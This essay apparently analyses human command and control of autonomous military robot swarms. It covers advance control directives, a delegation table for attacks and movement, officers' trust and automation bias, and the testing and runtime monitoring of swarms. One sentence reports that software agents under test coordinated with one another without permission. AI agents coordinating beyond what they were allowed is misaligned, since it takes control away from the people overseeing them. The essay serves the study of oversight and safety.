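The weakness in his argument is that he requires so little for control. He says that a person who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun but is using it negligently. If that counts as control, people are protected by well-chosen limits rather than by control itself, and the question becomes how good those limits have to be.

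Wood would probably accept this. He says he is not making a positive case for unsupervised weapons, and that the law may rule out many of them. He also assumes users act in good faith and know their weapons, and he excludes weapons that learn in the field. Those assumptions are reasonable for a philosophical argument, but a force of 300 people also needs rules that still work when a tired officer sets the limits badly.

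Swarms make his standard harder to meet. He points out that a machine with a single grenade can't bring down a multi-storey building, but a hundred such machines might. Limits therefore have to apply to the group as well as to each robot.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich offers a more exact test, which Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss. A commander controls an outcome if some order would produce it in all relevantly similar situations, and if the outcome would not occur without that order. In the village example, the vehicles would have stayed on the main road under the same delivery order if the other swarm had reported the road clear. By this test, the officer controlled whether deliveries took place but not whether vehicles entered the village.

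### How small is small enough?

The sharpest disagreement is over an existing weapon, the British Brimstone missile, which in one mode searches for targets inside a box that an operator has marked. Wood uses a similar case, in which a soldier wants every armoured vehicle in a grid square destroyed and sends a weapon that can do it. He concludes that the soldier's will accounts for every vehicle the weapon attacks.

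Amoroso and Tamburrini object that the operator believes there are valid targets in the box, but the missile selects which to attack. They admit the case is borderline, but would not exempt it from their default. They also report that the Royal Air Force found the missile's autonomous mode incompatible with its rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and had the missile modified so that a person could select targets with a laser. This was one air force's judgement in one campaign, but that air force had good reason to want the missile to work.

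Even so, the two sides are close in principle. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept limits set in advance if they restricted the area and time so tightly that a person was still clearly choosing the target. Wood also wants narrow limits, but neither side gives a figure for how narrow they must be.

The longer a weapon searches, the more likely it is that a civilian vehicle will enter the marked area. Suppose such vehicles enter at random, on average once every two hours. The chance that at least one enters within t hours is 1 − e^(−t/2), which is about 4% for a five-minute search and about 99% for nine hours, the Harpy's maximum.

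If each of the thirty swarms in the example force searches such an area for five minutes, the chance that a civilian vehicle enters at least one of the areas is about 71%. A vehicle that enters won't necessarily come to harm, because the software may recognise it as civilian. But an officer who checks only one swarm's limits will see only the 4%, so someone on the staff has to work out the combined risk of everything the officers have authorised.

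### Writing the authority down

If people give authority in advance, they need a record of what it covers. Devitt (2023) proposed one in the chapter *Meaningful Human Command*. Her "advance control directive" records what people have decided, after deliberation and before deployment, to authorise an autonomous system to do while people can't intervene.

Devitt takes the model from medicine. Since the 1970s, patients have used advance care directives to refuse treatments such as tube feeding or resuscitation in case they later become unable to decide. A directive is supposed to result from repeated conversations with people who know the likely outcomes. She wants commanders to think in the same slow way about events that will be too fast, too numerous or too drawn out for anyone to follow as they happen.

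Her proposal would work roughly like this:

1. **Planning.** The commander works with lawyers, technical and operational experts, and specialists in simulation and decision-making. They rehearse the mission in simulation, slowing down fast systems and speeding up slow ones so that people can follow each decision. For a swarm, they run many cases and study how much the results vary.
2. **Writing.** The directive describes the system, the conditions it needs, the missions it may carry out and the legal rules that apply. It also records the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, the safety procedures, the arrangements for damaged machines and the records the system must keep.
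3. **Signing.** The commander who signs needs detailed knowledge of the system. More senior commanders need a summary of its main decision points, and as a general rule they would accept ultimate responsibility for deploying it.
4. **Operating.** The system compares what it senses with the situations in the directive and takes only actions that the directive permits.
5. **Reporting.** When contact returns, the system gives the commander its records, and the planners use them to improve the next directive.

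The planners also have to consider what the system will fail to do. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel should help a stranded boat if helping would reveal its position. If the directive doesn't cover such cases, the vessel may leave the boat without help by default, and the commander would be responsible for that too.

The list of contents has no separate entry for expiry, although Devitt ties a directive to "a specified temporal period" and leaves the details to each state. Roff and Moyes suggest that a person should start a system while the information behind the decision is still relevant. A directive could therefore lapse at a fixed time, and sooner if the officer who signed it loses command of the swarm or if a fact it relied on turns out to be wrong. Most of the directive's authority could also end when contact returns, because a person can then decide again.

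Under the version of meaningful human command that Hepworth and colleagues defend, a vehicle may depart from its instructions to serve the commander's intent when something unexpected happens. Devitt's directive does not allow this. Her version suits the use of force better, because people can examine the permitted actions beforehand. It works less well for problems such as a blocked road, because nobody can list every obstacle.

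Devitt argues that if using an autonomous weapon is justified in a particular case, there should be a directive that sets out the justification and allows others to scrutinise it. She doesn't claim that signing a directive makes a weapon acceptable. One of her less controversial examples is robots that enter tunnels to find trapped miners.

### Does the medical comparison hold?

A patient's advance directive has authority because it concerns her own body. She bears the consequences, so her values and attitude to risk should decide. But when a commander writes down a high tolerance for risk, much of that risk falls on other people, and those whom a weapon harms have not agreed to it.

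A related objection is that commanders might take the process less seriously because they are not in danger themselves. Devitt replies that they still risk being held legally and morally responsible, and risk moral injury, which is lasting distress from having been involved in something wrong. These risks may make commanders more careful, but they don't give commanders anyone's consent.

A better reply is that nobody in war, not even a soldier who aims in person, obtains the consent of the people they harm. The absence of consent is therefore no reason to prefer approval on the spot to authority given in advance. But if the directive's authority doesn't come from consent, it has to come from the law and the chain of command. The commander's preferences could then make the limits stricter than the law requires, but never looser. That makes a directive more like rules of engagement, the orders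 that tell troops when they may use force, than like a patient's wishes. Devitt expects the directive to connect with those rules.

The medical model is more useful as a guide to procedure. A patient's directive carries less weight if she received misleading information or had only one conversation about it. Similarly, a commander who signs after a single briefing, or without hearing about a known fault, has a weak claim to have made the decision. Investigators could check how many briefings the commander had and whether they covered the known faults.

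Changing circumstances are a more serious problem. Devitt reports that care directives have helped in some cases, including with dementia patients, but that much evidence indicates they fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Conditions near the end of life change quickly, and patients rarely discuss every situation that might arise. She warns armed forces to take this evidence seriously.

Suppose an officer in the example force signs a directive at 18:00 allowing supply vehicles to use a village track between 02:00 and 04:00, because the streets are empty then. At midnight, families from a flooded district arrive and go to sleep beside the track. A human driver would see at once that the reason for the permission no longer applied.

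Devitt replies that machines, unlike people, can be confined to a small set of functions and won't change their minds about the agreement. The first point is sound and is a good reason to authorise very little. The second is less reassuring here, because the vehicles would keep acting on a permission that no longer made sense. In a hospital, relatives and doctors interpret a directive at the bedside, but there is nobody beside the track to do that. The vehicles would stop for people there only if the planners had thought to add "stop if there are people near the road" and the sensors could recognise people lying in the dark.

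Emergent behaviour is another problem. Devitt concedes that a directive may not explain it, and she leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough.

Advance authority still has a clear advantage over approval on the spot because it allows more time to think. A commander can spend days on a directive with lawyers and engineers, while an officer on watch may have two minutes to consider a request. But a force can use both. The directive could settle which attacks would be lawful and acceptable, and an officer could then confirm shortly before each one that the facts still hold. Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for targets chosen at the planning stage works in much this way.

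### A delegation table for the example force

The table illustrates how the example task force might divide these decisions. The figures are invented, and a real force would have to set its own after testing its machines and taking legal advice. The last column marks where the three positions (control over each attack, command by intent, and limits set beforehand) disagree.

| Action | Who decides | Limits of place, time and number | What the swarm reports | If contact is lost | Do the positions disagree? |
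|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | Software, within an officer's order | Listed roads or airspace; 12 hours; up to 100 robots | Any route or delay outside the plan | Finish the trip if the limits allow; otherwise wait somewhere safe or return | No |
| Sensing | Software, within an area an officer sets | One district; 24 hours; one swarm | Places it couldn't see and identifications it is unsure of | Continue until the time limit and store the data | No |
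| Sharing data | Software, using an officer's list of recipients | Swarms in the same district; data expire after 30 minutes; up to five recipients | Who received the data, and any corrections | Start no new task with expired data | **Yes, if the data could lead to an attack** |
| Reassigning robots between swarms | Software for unarmed robots; an officer for armed or allied ones | Neighbouring areas; two hours; up to ten robots | Every transfer | Make no new transfers; return borrowed robots after two hours | **Yes, if the robots are armed** |
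| Attacking unoccupied military objects | An officer, for each target; advance authority only for defence against incoming missiles and drones | One marked area; five minutes for an approval or one hour for a defensive watch; a fixed number of attacks | Each attack, its result and any doubt about the target | Hold fire, unless a person on site can still stop the system | **Yes** |
| Attacking people, or occupied vehicles and buildings | An officer, who chooses each target | One place; two minutes; one attack | Beforehand, the evidence and who else is nearby; afterwards, the result | Hold fire; any earlier approval lapses | **Yes** |

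The row for people follows Amoroso and Tamburrini's default, in which software may suggest targets but a person chooses. Amoroso and Tamburrini would also want states to agree on the exception for missile defence before any force relied on it. Hepworth and colleagues set no rules for attacks on people, but their argument suggests they would think both rows on attacks depend too much on radio contact. Wood could accept advance authority in either row if the limits were narrow enough for the officer to foresee what the swarm would attack.

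The table sets stricter rules for attacks on people for a practical reason as well as a moral one. A fighter, unlike a radar, can surrender or be too badly wounded to fight, and the law then protects that person from attack. If an officer had approved the attack an hour earlier, that decision couldn't take account of the change, and the software would have to recognise it without help. The drawback of the stricter rule is that the force can attack people only as fast as its officers can judge each case properly. If they start approving requests without reading them, the rule no longer protects anyone.

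The rows on data and reassignment can undermine the stricter rows below them, even though they look administrative. Suppose a directive lets an air swarm defend a port against incoming drones in a marked area. If another swarm wrongly reports a civilian drone as hostile, the defending swarm might shoot it down without breaking any of its own limits. The officer who authorises an attack should therefore know the source and age of any data that could lead to it.

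Limits on numbers can be hard to enforce in a swarm because the vehicles have to keep a shared count. If no more than ten vehicles may use a village track at once and the network splits in two, each half could allow ten, putting twenty on the track. Giving each half an allowance of five beforehand would prevent this, provided that the network splits into those same halves. If it splits differently, it would be safer for every vehicle to wait until the count is reliable again.

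### When contact is lost

No single default suits every row. A delivery vehicle that stops when it loses contact might block the road for an ambulance, and a drone that waits in the air will eventually run out of power. The safest movement depends on where the robot is and what it is carrying, so the officer should set the default for each mission. Continuing to sense usually does little harm.

Under the table's simpler rule for attacks, losing contact never increases a swarm's authority. An opponent therefore can't loosen the commander's limits by jamming communications, as one could have in the evacuation story.

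Holding fire means an opponent could use the same jammer to stop an attack. Hepworth and colleagues are right that this is a serious weakness in a war against a capable enemy. When the force chooses to attack, it can often accept being stopped and try again later. But a missile defence that stops working under jamming may get people killed within seconds, so the table lists it as allowed to continue if somebody on site, such as a ship's crew, can still switch it off.

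If an officer authorizes an attack for five minutes and the link fails in the third, the officer can't call it off when a family walks into the area in the fourth. Wood would object that the failed link doesn't make the authority any less considered. That is true of the original decision, but the officer can no longer correct it. How much this matters depends on how often officers call off attacks, which a force could measure in exercises by changing the scene after approval.

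The swarm also needs a rule for when to treat contact as lost. If it waits through ten minutes of silence first, it could act on a two-minute approval long after the reasons for it had changed. Each approval therefore needs its own timer that runs whether or not the link works. When the link returns, the swarm should report what has changed and wait for a new decision before it attacks anything.

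## Are the robots members of the team or equipment?

The robots are equipment when it comes to authority and blame. An officer can't promote or discipline a swarm, even though one that keeps carrying out the officer's order after losing contact looks a little like a trusted subordinate. People may still have to work with the robots in some of the ways they work with colleagues. Whether people call the robots "team members" or "equipment" may also affect how readily they accept a robot's advice and how much they will risk to save one.

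### What "teammate" implies

Hepworth and colleagues, citing a 2021 report by Neads, Galbreath and Farrell, write that machines' roles in command and control are "shifting from tools to teammates". A teammate has a role that others rely on and a place in the chain of command, and teammates expect things of one another. In the medicine deliveries, the staff expect the land swarm to bring supplies to the clinics and report delays, and the swarm's software depends on the staff to answer its requests. A truck with a driver doesn't need to be a teammate in this sense, because the staff deal with the driver.

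A staff manual can describe all of these arrangements without treating the swarm as a member of the force. The swarm is in the chain of command only in that it receives orders and sends back reports. It can't hold rank, because rank gives a person authority over others and makes them answerable for using it.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow makes the moral version of this objection in *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a US Army War College podcast with the political scientist Paul Lushenko and the philosopher Adam Henschke. He says that computers won't feel regret or stand trial for war crimes, and that they can't explain to a grieving relative why a son has died. Better software might make fewer mistakes, but it wouldn't change this.

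Describing people and robots as a team can also hide who made the decisions. For example, "The team rerouted the vehicles through the village" leaves out the officer who ordered the deliveries and the designers who decided whether villages would appear on the screen.

Calling people and robots a team does not establish who leads. Scharre calls a person directing machines a "centaur", after the creature with a human head and a horse's body. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) think the reverse is more likely, with people working under the control, supervision or command of AI. They compare this arrangement to the minotaur, which had a bull's head on a human body.

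The example task force could become a minotaur without anyone intending it. Suppose the land swarm's software detects a broken axle, picks the nearest mechanic and sends her to the roadside. If the officers always approve such requests, the software effectively determines where the mechanics go, even though nobody would call this a machine commanding a soldier. Sparrow gives the example of a soldier at a checkpoint who, when asked what he is doing there, says a computer told him to be there. Sparrow doubts that this answer would win over the local population.

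Henschke thinks civilians would distrust an invading force whose decisions came from AI, even if it obeyed every law of war, though he allows that familiarity might change this. Both are predictions, but they are plausible enough for a commander to want a named officer behind every order that a person receives. The word "teammate" can help designers think about how people and robots will coordinate, but it is a poor choice for orders and investigations, which need to identify who decided.

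### Would soldiers accept direction from a machine?

Researchers often assume that young soldiers will trust AI in future wars. Lushenko and Sparrow's *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024) examined what shapes that trust among trainee officers. They classify military AI by the level of the decisions it makes and by whether people or machines have oversight. In their scheme, minotaur warfare combines battlefield decisions with machine oversight.

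In the podcast, Lushenko says they found that cadets can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare about as much as they already trust AI used for strategic decisions. That doesn't mean cadets would rather take direction from a machine than from a person. It also doesn't mean the machine would deserve their trust, since an army could train its cadets to trust a bad system. Henschke draws this distinction between being trusted and deserving trust in the same conversation.

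Lushenko adds that senior officers have learned to support technologies they don't trust, because their leaders consider those technologies essential. If so, an officer's willingness to deploy with a swarm may be a poor guide to what that officer thinks of it.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) provides more detailed evidence on senior officers, from a survey at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the Army was using in a large war, then rated their trust in it. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control people kept and how many civilians died.

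Trust in the technology was higher when people kept some control than when it was fully autonomous. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Trust was also somewhat higher for gathering intelligence than for strikes.

Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the officers rated technologies used on the battlefield, so the results are also relevant to swarms. The results support keeping a person in charge, especially of attacks. However, the officers reacted to descriptions, and someone who says they distrust autonomous systems may still approve every request from a real one that is working well.

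### Too much trust and too little

A supervisor can trust a machine too much (automation bias) or too little (algorithm aversion). Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested for both by observing what people did with a machine's advice. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age from nine countries who had also attended university.

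Each person saw ten pictures of aircraft and had to say, under time pressure, whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right.

In 9% of the 1,592 trials used to measure this, civilians switched to a wrong answer because the AI recommended it. Cadets were less prone to this error and also changed their answers less often in general. The paper's tables list the overall rates of change as 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, while its text gives 6.5% and 11.6%. Either way, cadets changed their answers between half and two-thirds as often as civilians.

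The cadets also changed more of their answers when told that the adviser had been tested extensively (8.5%) than when told it was still being tested (4.6%). For the civilians, the figures were almost the same (11.7% and 11.4%). The cadets' response is encouraging for a force that wants its officers to adjust their trust to the evidence. But the advisers described as well tested in the experiment were no more likely to be right, so this response would help only if what a force tells its officers about testing is true.

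Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates what the experiment showed. The researchers compared two groups without training either, and they acknowledge that they can't prove military education caused the difference.

At least part of it has a simpler explanation. In practice rounds with no time limit, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the civilians only 52%, barely better than chance, so the civilians had more reason to take advice. The civilians had also answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI tools.

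More accurate machines won't necessarily prevent automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen a swarm choose a good route 500 times has little reason to examine the next one closely, even though it could run through a village.

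Too little trust in a machine can be as harmful as too much. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Swarms add a complication because a supervisor has to judge many machines at once. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes a "pull-down effect", in which one unreliable machine lowers people's trust in all the others. Losing trust in all of them would usually be a mistake if the robots are of different makes, but it may be reasonable if they run the same software, since they can share a fault. The supervisor needs to know whether the drone misread the road because its camera was dirty or because the software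 can't distinguish a shadow from a landslide.

### New work and lost skills

Armed forces have been slow to reorganise around such problems. *Trust in AI*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, says that today's forces are organised much like the professional armies of Europe after Napoleon. It argues that too many people still do work that technology does better, and that planners pay too little attention to what people should contribute instead. The paper builds on an earlier report by the defence company QinetiQ, which has an interest in that argument, but it is still fair to ask what people should contribute.

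The swarm trials already needed new posts, such as an engineer to watch the robots' health, and the example force would probably need others. One officer could track which swarms exchange data and whose standing limits apply to them. Another could run the exercises that include deliberately wrong requests. Neither officer would need a pilot's skills, but both would need to be senior enough to interrupt an operation.

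Training would have to cover more than the controls. According to Kahn and colleagues, research suggests that the best protection against automation bias is a design that makes people check the machine's output independently. In training, officers could work out a route themselves before seeing the software's route. They would also need practice with the software switched off.

Officers who only watch software handle difficult cases may lose the skill of deciding and be unready when the software fails. People develop practical moral judgement by dealing with such cases themselves, and Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, calls the loss of this judgement "moral deskilling". The report reviews other people's research, mostly with civilian disaster response in mind, and does not measure how quickly soldiers lose these skills.

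The severity of the problem depends on which decisions reach the officer. If the example force's software settles the routine requests and passes on the hard ones, its officers may get more practice at difficult decisions than they would by approving every turn. But each hard case would have to arrive with enough detail for the officer to think about it, because officers learn very little from approving a one-line summary.

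### Should the machine watch the officer?

Some researchers want software to take over more of the work when a supervisor is overloaded. The software would estimate the supervisor's mental state from signs such as brain activity, heart rate, breathing and eye movements. Longo wrote his report for a Dutch project that is exploring this idea as it develops swarms for soldiers and emergency workers.

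Software that takes over from an overloaded supervisor is appealing because a tired supervisor may miss things. But overload often comes when something has gone wrong, which is when the supervisor's judgement is most valuable. At Fort Campbell, for instance, one burst of overload came while the supervisor was clearing a jam of robots. Software that took over then might have helped, or it might have taken control from the one person who understood the jam.

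The measurements can also be wrong, since stress may look like a heavy workload, as it probably did at times at Fort Campbell. A system that relied on them might give a swarm more freedom because its officer was frightened, even though the officer was coping. That might be acceptable for movement and sensing within the limits already set, but a change in the officer's pulse should never increase the swarm's authority to attack.

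Longo also warns that a force may start using the data for other purposes. A heart-rate record collected to prevent fatigue could end up in a promotion file. Consent offers little protection in a workplace hierarchy, and even less in an army. The software may misread people whose attention or senses work in unusual ways, and treat a capable officer as unfit. Longo wants operators to be able to see why the software changed its level of autonomy and to override the change. A force could also keep the readings out of personnel files and delete them after each shift.

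### Watching harm they did not choose

Distance might seem to protect supervisors from the lasting distress of moral injury, because they are in no physical danger and, with a swarm, may not have chosen the act that caused the harm. Some writers on the ethics of war argue that armed forces have a duty to use remote and autonomous systems, partly because these would shield operators from guilt and trauma.

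Longo replies that research on military drone operators contradicts this. Cameras and sensors can bring operators very close to the people they watch, while leaving them unable to help. Operators also lack what he calls the "moral permission" that soldiers usually feel when they are in danger themselves. They can feel remorse even when they have broken no rule and nobody holds them responsible.

If one of the forty rerouted vehicles hit a village resident, the officer on watch might see it on a screen. The officer didn't choose the track and perhaps couldn't have stopped the vehicle in time. Those facts could matter a great deal to an investigator but bring the officer little comfort. According to Longo, a constant flow of data can also give operators an illusion of control, which makes them feel even more powerless when a sensor or link fails.

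It is uncertain how far the findings from drone operators apply to swarms. A drone operator who watches one house on camera for a week may come to know the family inside. A supervisor of a hundred robots may see only icons, and learn about an injured resident from a report the next morning. That supervisor might feel less involved, or guilty for not having watched.

Either way, the force should plan to support its supervisors rather than assume that remote work is safe for them. The review after an incident also matters, because people tend to blame whoever was nearest the machine. Longo would have reviewers distinguish between people who were overloaded or lacked the skills, people who knowingly broke a rule, and people who reasonably disagreed with the rule. An officer who was watching six swarms when the vehicle hit the resident might need a smaller workload rather than a reprimand.

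### Risking a robot or a soldier

If a robot and a soldier can do a dangerous job equally well, the commander should send the robot. Often they can't, or the people who depend on the result don't believe they can. Lushenko cites a 2019 study by Macdonald and Schneider, who found that soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to uncrewed ones when troops on the ground were under fire. For those troops, a pilot's safety may matter less than getting help they trust.

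Attachment can also distort the choice. A crew that has worked with the same robot for months may hesitate to send it into danger, or may take risks to bring it back. This is probably more common with a single robot that a crew repairs every day than with a hundred interchangeable ones, so in the example force it might affect the mechanics more than the officers who direct the swarms.

Calling a robot a "teammate" could get somebody killed, because soldiers accept great danger to rescue a comrade. The commander should state plainly in orders that nobody is to risk their life to recover a robot unless losing it would endanger other people, for instance if an enemy could use its data to find a clinic.

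The same applies to people outside the force. A soldier under attack may shoot to save his own life, but a robot has no life to save, so it should accept damage rather than endanger a bystander. For example, a delivery vehicle whose brakes fail on the village track should steer into the ditch.

Sending robots can also make a commander too willing to take risks. A commander might cancel a night delivery because the flooded road is too dangerous for a driver, then approve it for a driverless vehicle. The driver is no longer at risk, but the families sleeping beside the road are in as much danger as before.

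## How can a commander know how the swarms will behave?

A commander can't know exactly what thirty swarms will do. Engineers can show that a swarm stays within certain limits under stated conditions, and test missions can give a rough upper bound on how often it fails. Both kinds of evidence get weaker when conditions change, and in a war an opponent will try to change those conditions.

### Why testing one swarm is not enough

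A test of one robot shows whether it can steer and stop, but not what a hundred robots will do together, because emergent behaviour comes from their interactions. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, studied five small robots that fetch and carry in a mock cloakroom. Each one wandered in search of things to carry and turned away from walls and other robots. In a simple simulation, the robots spent more time avoiding obstacles and one another than searching or carrying. Nobody had programmed the group to do this, and a single robot would have had far less to avoid.

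Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that some experts consider swarm behaviour inherently unpredictable, while others think people can predict simple patterns but not the details. In 2020 they found no general method for working out a swarm's behaviour from the rules its members follow.

Similar effects can arise between swarms. The example task force's 30 swarms form 435 pairs (30 × 29 / 2), 4,060 groups of three, and more than a billion possible groups of all sizes. Testing each pair for one day would take more than 14 months, and it would still miss any problem that arises only when three swarms interact.

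If the ten swarms in each domain were identical, there would be only six kinds of pair to test, such as air with air or air with land. But even identical land swarms can have different maps and tasks, and an ally's swarm may run software that the task force can't inspect. Updates also make old results less useful. New software for the ten land swarms would affect 245 of the 435 pairs.

Users can change the conditions too. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) noted that American troops often used uncrewed systems in ways their engineers had not anticipated. Most experience with them at the time came from places where nobody challenged American control of the air, and the board warned about jamming and cyber-attacks.

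An opponent is a harder problem than bad weather because it looks for the conditions in which a swarm fails. If a shadow can make an air swarm report a landslide, someone could cause that mistake on purpose and send forty vehicles through the village. Testers can build a stand-in for an enemy swarm, but when two real swarms react to each other, they may do something neither side has seen in trials.

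In July 2026, software agents under test coordinated with one another without permission. They were not robots, but the case shows that separate programs can act as a group when nobody intended it.

### Finding the connections that matter

Nobody can test every combination, so the staff need to find the ones most likely to cause harm. In *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, Assaad and Hepworth propose five guidelines for enlarging teams of people, robots and swarms. The last column of the table applies the guidelines to the medicine deliveries.

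| Guideline | What planners should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Decide whether the swarm acts as one agent or many, and set its goals to match | If a vehicle breaks down, decide whether another must take over its load |
| Goals | Define individual and shared goals, and a way to monitor them | Deliver 12 loads to the eastern clinic by 16:00, with a nurse confirming receipt |
| Information | Identify safety-critical information and how to check it in time | Have a second drone check a reported landslide |
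| Communication | Decide what communication the team needs and how to manage it | Send corrections to every swarm that received the first report |
| Interdependence | Map who depends on whom, and monitor the critical points | Watch the road reports, because forty vehicles depend on them |

Agency comes first because it affects the other goals. If drones share a goal, they can cover for one that fails, but no drone's task is fixed in advance.

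Assaad and Hepworth want every goal to be specific, with a time limit and a yes-or-no test of whether the team has achieved it. Such goals make testing easier but can reward the wrong result. For example, the drones that left medicine outside an empty clinic would have met a goal of delivering 12 loads. The nurse's confirmation is meant to catch this kind of failure.

They describe three difficulties that grow with a team's size. Planners have to judge both the risk from each robot and its effect on everyone else. People decide more slowly than machines, so waiting for a person can make a robot miss its deadline. The team also has more communication to manage. Even checking a piece of information may take minutes the operation doesn't have. Air and land vehicles also come from industries with different safety standards.

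The interdependence map is probably the most useful part for testing. If it showed that only 40 of the 435 pairs share data or space, the staff could test those first. But the map can become outdated during a mission if software can lend robots to another swarm or send data to a new recipient, creating a connection that nobody tested. The force would have to block connections that aren't on the map, or accept that its test results don't cover them.

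Assaad and Hepworth leave trust and ethics out of the framework and report no trial of it. They apply it on paper to an Australian Army project that combines air and land robots for reconnaissance. The framework is a sensible planning checklist, but there is no evidence yet that teams using it have fewer accidents.

### Simulation, proof and field trials

Before testing, engineers need to define failure for the whole swarm. According to *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023), existing international robot standards cover individual robots but not swarms. The paper proposes a six-stage process that runs alongside development, from setting the scope and safety requirements to verifying and deploying the swarm.

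The sample requirements for the cloakroom cover how the swarm behaves when equipment fails. Fewer than 10% of the robots may stand still outside the delivery area at any time. If a tenth of the swarm loses all communication, the number standing still must rise by less than 10%. An armed force would have to choose its own thresholds, but testing a swarm only with every radio working would not be very useful.

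The 2024 cloakroom study shows how different methods can complement one another. The researchers tested the rule that no robot may enter a marked area in front of the fire exit. They ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator and ten in a more detailed one that included friction and collisions. They also used model checking, in which software explores every state of a simplified mathematical model and, if the rule can fail there, produces a sequence of steps that breaks it. Finally, they ran five 200-second trials with real robots.

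Every method showed the swarm breaking the rule, but to different degrees. A robot was in the forbidden area about 7% of the time in the model based on the simple simulation, and 23% of the time with data from the detailed simulation. The real robots spent an average of 73 out of 200 seconds there, or about 37%.

Five physical trials are too few to estimate that last figure precisely, and the robots moved partly at random. Still, the simulations correctly predicted the problem but underestimated it. A commander who sees a low failure rate in simulation should ask how the same simulator's earlier predictions compared with real trials.

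Formal proof has a similar limit, because it applies only to a model of the robots. Model checking can establish that a rule holds in every state of the model, which no number of trials can do. But a proof that supply vehicles never enter a village would depend on the map showing the village and on each vehicle knowing its position to within a stated error. If an opponent fed the vehicles false positions, they could enter the village even though the proof was still valid.

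Field trials test those assumptions, but researchers seldom run them. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) surveyed 330 recent papers on controlling or verifying swarms. Of these, only 8% included an outdoor experiment, and 1% tested more than three drones outdoors.

Their own outdoor trials with eight drones show what indoor tests miss. Their simulator assumed a perfect radio network, but outdoors each drone received only about 60% of the messages it should have. One calculation that was meant to stop after five milliseconds ran for about fifteen. In the first round of flights, two drones also had longer worst-case radio delays than the others, even though all eight had the same hardware and software.

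### Monitors that stop a robot

Those drones carried a monitor, a program that checks for danger during the mission and intervenes. Every half second, each drone calculated a box containing everywhere it could be during the next four seconds, allowing for errors in its position and speed. It radioed the box to the others. If its box overlapped one it had received, it braked and hovered until the ground station gave the all-clear.

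To test the monitors, Phillips and colleagues interrupted a mission and ordered all the drones to fly to the same point. The monitors detected all 140 attempts to force a collision, on average 3.2 seconds before impact. This is good evidence that the method can work outdoors with ordinary equipment.

It worked despite the poor radio network because each drone had several chances to receive a warning. With 40% of messages lost, the chance of losing five in a row is 0.4^5, or about 1%, so at least one gets through about 99% of the time. If jamming raised the loss to 90%, that figure would fall to about 41%. These figures hold only if each loss is independent, and a jammer could easily block all five messages.

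In this design, a drone that receives no box detects no danger. A more cautious monitor could stop any drone that hadn't heard from its neighbours, but then an opponent could halt the whole swarm by jamming it. Designers have to choose which of these failures to risk, and the commander should know their choice.

Phillips and colleagues calculate that each drone's computer could check a swarm of 3,968, more than the total number of robots in the example force. They stress that the radio network would fail well before the swarm reached that size.

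Also, the monitor only prevents collisions between drones that exchange boxes, so it wouldn't detect an enemy drone or a person on a roof. A monitor that keeps vehicles out of a village would be simpler in one respect, because each vehicle could compare its position with a map without data from the others. It would still work under jamming, provided the vehicles could determine their positions.

Stopping can itself cause harm, for instance if a vehicle blocks an ambulance, so someone has to test what happens after the stop.

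### Staged release and retesting

With staged release, a force starts small and expands only when the results justify it. The example force might send ten supply vehicles down an empty road, then a full swarm, and only then let the air swarm's reports change the vehicles' route. Each stage limits the harm from a surprise. But success at one stage is only weak evidence that the next will succeed, because some problems, such as the jam near the launch area at Fort Campbell, appear only in large groups.

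After an update, a swarm should go back to an earlier stage of testing. The force could keep a fixed set of difficult missions, run them in simulation after every change, and repeat some of them in the field. Phillips and colleagues used the same packaged software in their simulator and their drones, so the drones flew with the version that had been tested.

Their results also show why it is worth repeating the whole test, not only the part that changed. Between two rounds of flights they fixed the slow calculation, which then finished almost on time. But the longest radio delay rose from just under one second to almost 2.8 seconds, out of a four-second warning period, and a test of the calculation alone would have missed this. They don't explain the rise, and the update may not have caused it.

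The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development. While the guidebook was in preparation, the Department of War explained that when human operators are removed from systems, the systems must be evaluated repeatedly as their abilities grow.

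Guidance on testing exists, but the methods may not be ready. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a page by the Department of Defense's testing office, says that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI systems and that the tools for assessing them are still emerging. A commander who hears that a swarm "has passed testing" should therefore ask which tests it passed, on which software version, and with how many other swarms nearby.

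### What 300 clean missions can prove

If the example force runs 300 test missions without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%.

If each mission fails with probability p, the chance that n independent missions all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives approximately

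p = 3/n

For 300 missions, that is 3/300, or 1%.

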